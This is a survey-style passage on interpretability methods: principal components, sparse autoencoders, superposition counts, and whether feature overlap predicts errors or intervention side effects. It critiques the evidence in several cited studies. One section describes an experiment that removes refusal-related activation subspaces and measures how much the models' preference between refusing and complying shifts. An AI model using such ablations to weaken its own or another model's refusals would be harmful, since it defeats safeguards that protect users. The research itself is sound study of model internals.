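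Principal components match the feature directions if the features are orthogonal, uncorrelated and contribute different amounts of variance. Small departures from these conditions can break the match. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions, equal variance and a correlation of 0.05. The principal components then point along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, halfway between the features, and the first component predicts each feature with an R² of only 0.525. Any other positive correlation, however small, would give the same component directions.

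The mismatch is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions, because there are at most m components, all orthogonal. Collecting more inputs doesn't solve the problem, because many sets of feature directions can produce the same covariance (see the covariance section).

If a researcher varies one property and holds others fixed, the leading principal component may predict that property well. This supports a claim that the network represents the property or that the property is accessible in its representations. It is harder to show that the component corresponds to a single feature, because it could combine several features that change together in the chosen inputs.

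Sparse autoencoders avoid two of these restrictions, since their directions can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions. But they may not find the network's own features. If two training runs had identified the same features, their directions would agree apart from order, sign and length. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained autoencoders with different random seeds, the directions agreed only partly.

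Shi and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Such evaluations test, for example, how well a written description predicts when a feature is active, or how editing along its direction changes the output.

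Random directions are unlikely to match features. Even the closest of 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature direction. A high score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has identified features, unless fully trained autoencoders score clearly higher than the constrained ones.

### Why variance is not importance

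A direction with a large eigenvalue varies a lot across inputs, but later layers may hardly use it. Suppose that two uncorrelated activations h_1 and h_2 have variances of 100 and 1, and that the network's output is

0.01 h_1 + 2 h_2.

The first activation, h_1, accounts for 99% of the variance in the layer but contributes only 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the output variance, while the second contributes 2² × 1 = 4. A reconstruction that keeps only h_1 therefore loses more than 99% of the output variance.

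More generally, if the output is v·h, an eigenvector u of the covariance with eigenvalue λ and length one contributes

λ (v·u)²

to the output's variance. The covariance determines λ but contains no information about v.

Experiments on language models show the same gap. In the tests by Li, Agrawal and colleagues described earlier, models answered science questions almost as well without the 50 leading eigenvectors, but much worse with only those 50. In Shi and colleagues' terms, those eigenvectors were not a functional substitute.

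The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers often judge by explained variance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on the remaining variance, which could account for a little of that behaviour or, as in the example above, nearly all of it.

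Templeton and colleagues therefore tested individual features in two other ways. For a feature that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, they tested representation by checking whether the bridge was reliably present in the text when the feature was active. They tested causal use by changing the feature's value and checking whether this had a relevant effect on the model's output. They acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to test whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations, as a mechanistic explanation would require.

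### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Bereska and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer represents. They add up each autoencoder feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all the features. If q_i is the resulting share for feature i, the effective number of features is

N_eff = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i),

and their measure of superposition is N_eff/m. Shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, give about 2.8 effective features.

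The formula is the same as for the effective rank, but the shares come from autoencoder features, which can outnumber the dimensions. Bereska and colleagues call a layer superposed when N_eff exceeds m.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five dimensions. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 40 features on the activations alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. This shows that the measure tracks differences between models, but a count that was always double the reference value would have the same correlation.

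The measure gave plausible results in several other small networks:

- **Algorithmic tasks:** networks that reversed or sorted short sequences had 12 and 10 effective features. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks below this number of dimensions, performance collapsed and N_eff/m did not rise above 1. They suggest that the features in these tasks were not sparse enough for superposition.
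- **Dropout:** randomly switching off neurons during training reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%. Dropout is known to make neurons more polysemantic, so polysemanticity and superposition can change in opposite directions.
- **Sudden generalisation:** in a network learning modular addition, the count fell sharply when the network began to solve unseen problems.

Bereska and colleagues also tested a proposed link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, training on adversarial examples should reduce it. But in small image classifiers with two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. These results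 contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they don't show whether superposition causes vulnerability.

### How the count depends on the dictionary

An autoencoder can raise the count by splitting a feature. Two features with equal shares give N_eff = 2. If the autoencoder divides one of them into two equally active parts, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the count rises to 2.8 even though the network hasn't changed.

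Bereska and colleagues tested how the count depends on dictionary size, using a network with 64 hidden neurons and autoencoders with half to 16 times as many features as neurons. The count kept growing with dictionary size when the training penalty on activations was weak, and levelled off when the penalty was strong enough. When the penalty was very strong, the autoencoder suppressed nearly all the features.

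Counting the features that are ever active is even less reliable. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these features, respectively, were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million active ones.

The entropy formula reduces this problem by giving rare features little weight. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 autoencoder features were active at least once. Bereska and colleagues give the effective number of features as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, both far more than the layer's roughly 500 dimensions.

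The low weight on rare features also means a count below m doesn't rule out superposition. Three features with activation shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an effective number of about 1.1, but if all three lie in one plane, at least two of them must overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings rather than as a literal count.

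They had first tried to detect split features from eigenvalues. Parts of one feature should tend to be active together, which would show up in a covariance matrix. They abandoned this approach because the rank of a covariance matrix can't exceed m.

The covariance of the activations has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, but a spectral analysis of the autoencoder's outputs could find more than m dimensions. In the example of two features on a line, the covariance of h has only one eigenvalue. The covariance matrix of the decoder's two outputs, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), has two non-zero eigenvalues, because the ReLU separates features that a linear readout cannot. The result of such an analysis would still depend on the dictionary.

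### What overlap implies about side effects

Researchers often measure overlap to predict the side effects of changing a feature. If two feature directions are close, changing one feature may also change the other, depending on how later layers read the two directions.

With the earlier overlapping directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), adding δw_1 to the activations increases feature 1 by δ. If the next layer reads feature 2 along w_2, the reading of feature 2 changes by 0.6δ. If the layer instead uses the exact readout (0, 1.25), that reading doesn't change.

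Removing a direction has different effects from adding one. Projecting out w_1 leaves the activations (0, 0.8 f_2), from which the exact readout still recovers feature 2. The projection was meant to erase feature 1, so the exact readout for feature 1, (1, −0.75), should now give zero. Instead it gives −0.6 f_2, which depends on feature 2.

Side effects can also occur without overlap. If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a later neuron computes h_1 + h_2, changing either feature changes that neuron's output.

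A high overlap score is a reason to test a pair of features for side effects, but it doesn't show that there will be any. A low score means that adding one feature has little effect on a readout along the other's direction, though the behaviours that rely on the two features may still depend on each other.

### Does overlap predict errors?

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap predicts which combinations of concepts a model gets wrong. They took vectors for the separate concepts from the model's activations and calculated an interference score without running the model on the combination. For each vector, they summed its absolute cosines with the others and divided by the number of vectors. The score is the largest of these results, so for two vectors it is half their absolute cosine.

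They first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". Higher interference scores usually went with more errors. In 11 of 13 settings, the score correlated more strongly with errors than either how often the concepts appeared in the training data or how often they appeared together.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks on identical data with different random seeds, and kept 75 that made enough errors to analyse. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of scores by how well each set predicted that network's errors. A network's own scores had an average rank of 42, where 75 is best and chance is 38. The difference from chance is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so much of the scores' predictive power may come from the shared training data.

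They then tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They included only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78% of them. The correlation between the interference score and correct answers was −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness. For two larger models, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.21.

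The result depends on a preprocessing step. Questions with similar formats or subjects formed clusters, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's mean from the activations before calculating cosines. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B was +0.18, because the clusters differed in both typical cosine and difficulty, which hid the negative relationship within each cluster. Here again, the largest differences between activations were not the ones relevant to the research question.

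### Errors across ten languages

Lu and colleagues' third test concerned facts that a model can recall in English but may fail to recall in another language. They took a vector for each fact from an English prompt and a subspace for each language from ordinary text. They predicted that the model would make more errors when a fact's vector lay closer to the subspace for the question's language.

For individual facts in Llama-3.2-3B, the score correlated negatively with correct answers in all ten languages. The correlation ranged from −0.29 in Dutch to −0.08 in Chinese, and every result was statistically significant. The score therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in Dutch and less than 1% in Chinese.

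The score can still help to find errors. In Dutch, where the model failed on 22% of the facts, Lu and colleagues ranked facts by interference score. Their average precision in finding failures was 42%, compared with 22% for a random ranking. In Korean, the score improved average precision only from 71% to 77%. In two other models, the score beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly from Chinese text.

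The results were less consistent for whole topics, such as national capitals. With 20 topics per language, the rank correlation between interference and accuracy ranged from −0.68 in Ukrainian to +0.11 in Vietnamese, and was significantly negative in five of the ten languages.

The score for languages also differs from subspace overlap in that it adds absolute cosines instead of squared ones, so it depends on which basis the researcher chooses. If a fact's vector lies along the first of two axes, the absolute cosines sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees within the same plane raises that sum to 1.41, while the sum of the squared cosines stays at 1. Two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can easily rotate this way between samples.

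All these results are correlational. Lu and colleagues didn't change the angle between any two concepts to see whether the number of errors changed. Facts that are rare in the training data could have both unusual representations and more errors. The SCAN experiments partly address this possibility, but researchers rarely have the complete training data of a large language model, so they usually can't apply the same controls.

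### Does overlap predict the effects of an intervention?

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* goes further by changing the activations. The researchers studied five categories of request that a language model might refuse, including harmful content, copyrighted material and deception. For each category, they compared the model's activations under instructions to comply and instructions to refuse, and took the two leading directions of the differences.

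They then removed one category's two-dimensional subspace from the activations and measured how much the model's preference between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" changed in every category. The preference was the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

| Model | Mean change in the same category | Mean change in other categories | Correlation between overlap and effect on other categories |
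|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.21 |

Removing a category's subspace changed the model's preference, which is evidence of causal use. The removal affected other categories almost as much as the category itself. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but, as in the persona experiment, the researchers did not match the amount of variance removed.

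The evidence about overlap itself is weaker. The researchers intervened on the subspaces but did not vary their overlap. They compared pairs of categories that already overlapped to different degrees, so the relationship in the last column is a correlation. In some pairs with high overlap, the categories had weak effects on each other, and in some with low overlap, they had strong effects.

The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on requests for harmful content, while the reverse intervention had little effect. Subspace overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

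The researchers also measured overlap in different subspaces from the ones they removed. Before calculating overlap, they took out two directions associated with refusing in general, because these made all the categories look similar. The intervention used the original subspaces, which still contained those directions. Removing the subspace for copyright requests could therefore change answers about harmful content by weakening refusal in general, even if the remaining parts of the two subspaces didn't overlap.

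The correlation also depended on how many directions the researchers removed before measuring overlap. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.54 with one direction removed, 0.43 with two, 0.32 with three and 0.02 with four. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.23 to −0.04.

The researchers propose that a subspace has larger side effects if it is close to the directions associated with the decision. Their main experiments support this in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, but when they discuss larger models, they associate stronger effects with larger angles. The proposal therefore needs further testing before anyone uses it to predict side effects.

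### Does reducing overlap make interventions cleaner?

A direct test has to change the overlap. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed it in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They fine-tuned the autoencoder with a penalty on the squared inner products between its 65,536 directions, then placed it after layer 13 so that all the model's information had to pass through it. They kept its directions fixed while they fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. They repeated this for four penalty strengths, including zero, and stronger penalties produced less overlap.

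Their theoretical argument assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction that it uses to write it. Under this assumption, the difference between the ideal output and the model's output after an intervention has an upper bound proportional to

(d − 1) × (mean squared overlap between directions).

Lower overlap reduces the bound, but the minimum total overlap derived earlier implies that this quantity can't fall below (d − m)/m. With 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions, the minimum is about 27.4, while random directions would give about 28.4. A penalty can therefore remove excess overlap that the autoencoder has learned, but it can't make all 65,536 features fully independent under this kind of readout.

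Miller and colleagues found 12 features that represented male first names. They took 30 mathematics problems about male characters, wrote each of the 12 names into them, and replaced the feature for that name with each of the other 11 in turn. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. A clean intervention should change the name in the answer without affecting the mathematics.

The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while mathematical accuracy stayed about the same. Because the researchers set the penalty themselves, this is better evidence that lower overlap helps than a comparison of pairs that happened to differ in overlap.

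But the success rate measures only whether the intended change occurred, and cleaner interventions should also have fewer side effects. Miller and colleagues measured side effects by the share of the original answer's tokens that appeared in the same order in the new answer (higher is better) and by the difference between the features active in the two answers (lower is better).

| Penalty strength | New name appears | Share of original tokens kept | Difference in active features |
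|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Between the two extremes | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Between the two extremes | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74.9% | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty slightly improved both measures of side effects, but the two milder penalties made them worse even though they also reduced overlap. If overlap were the main cause, side effects should have fallen steadily as the penalty increased.

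The penalty also affected more than the overlap. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the language model separately around each autoencoder, so the four models may have learned to use the features differently. The improvement of nearly 13 points could come from stronger or more consistent responses to the name features rather than from less interference between them. The unchanged mathematics score is a limited test of side effects, because the answer to a problem doesn't depend on the character's name.

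The existing experiment could provide a sharper test. Its 12 names form 66 pairs of features, and the penalty probably reduced the overlap of some pairs more than others. If interference explains the improvement, replacing one name with another should have improved most for the pairs whose overlap fell most.
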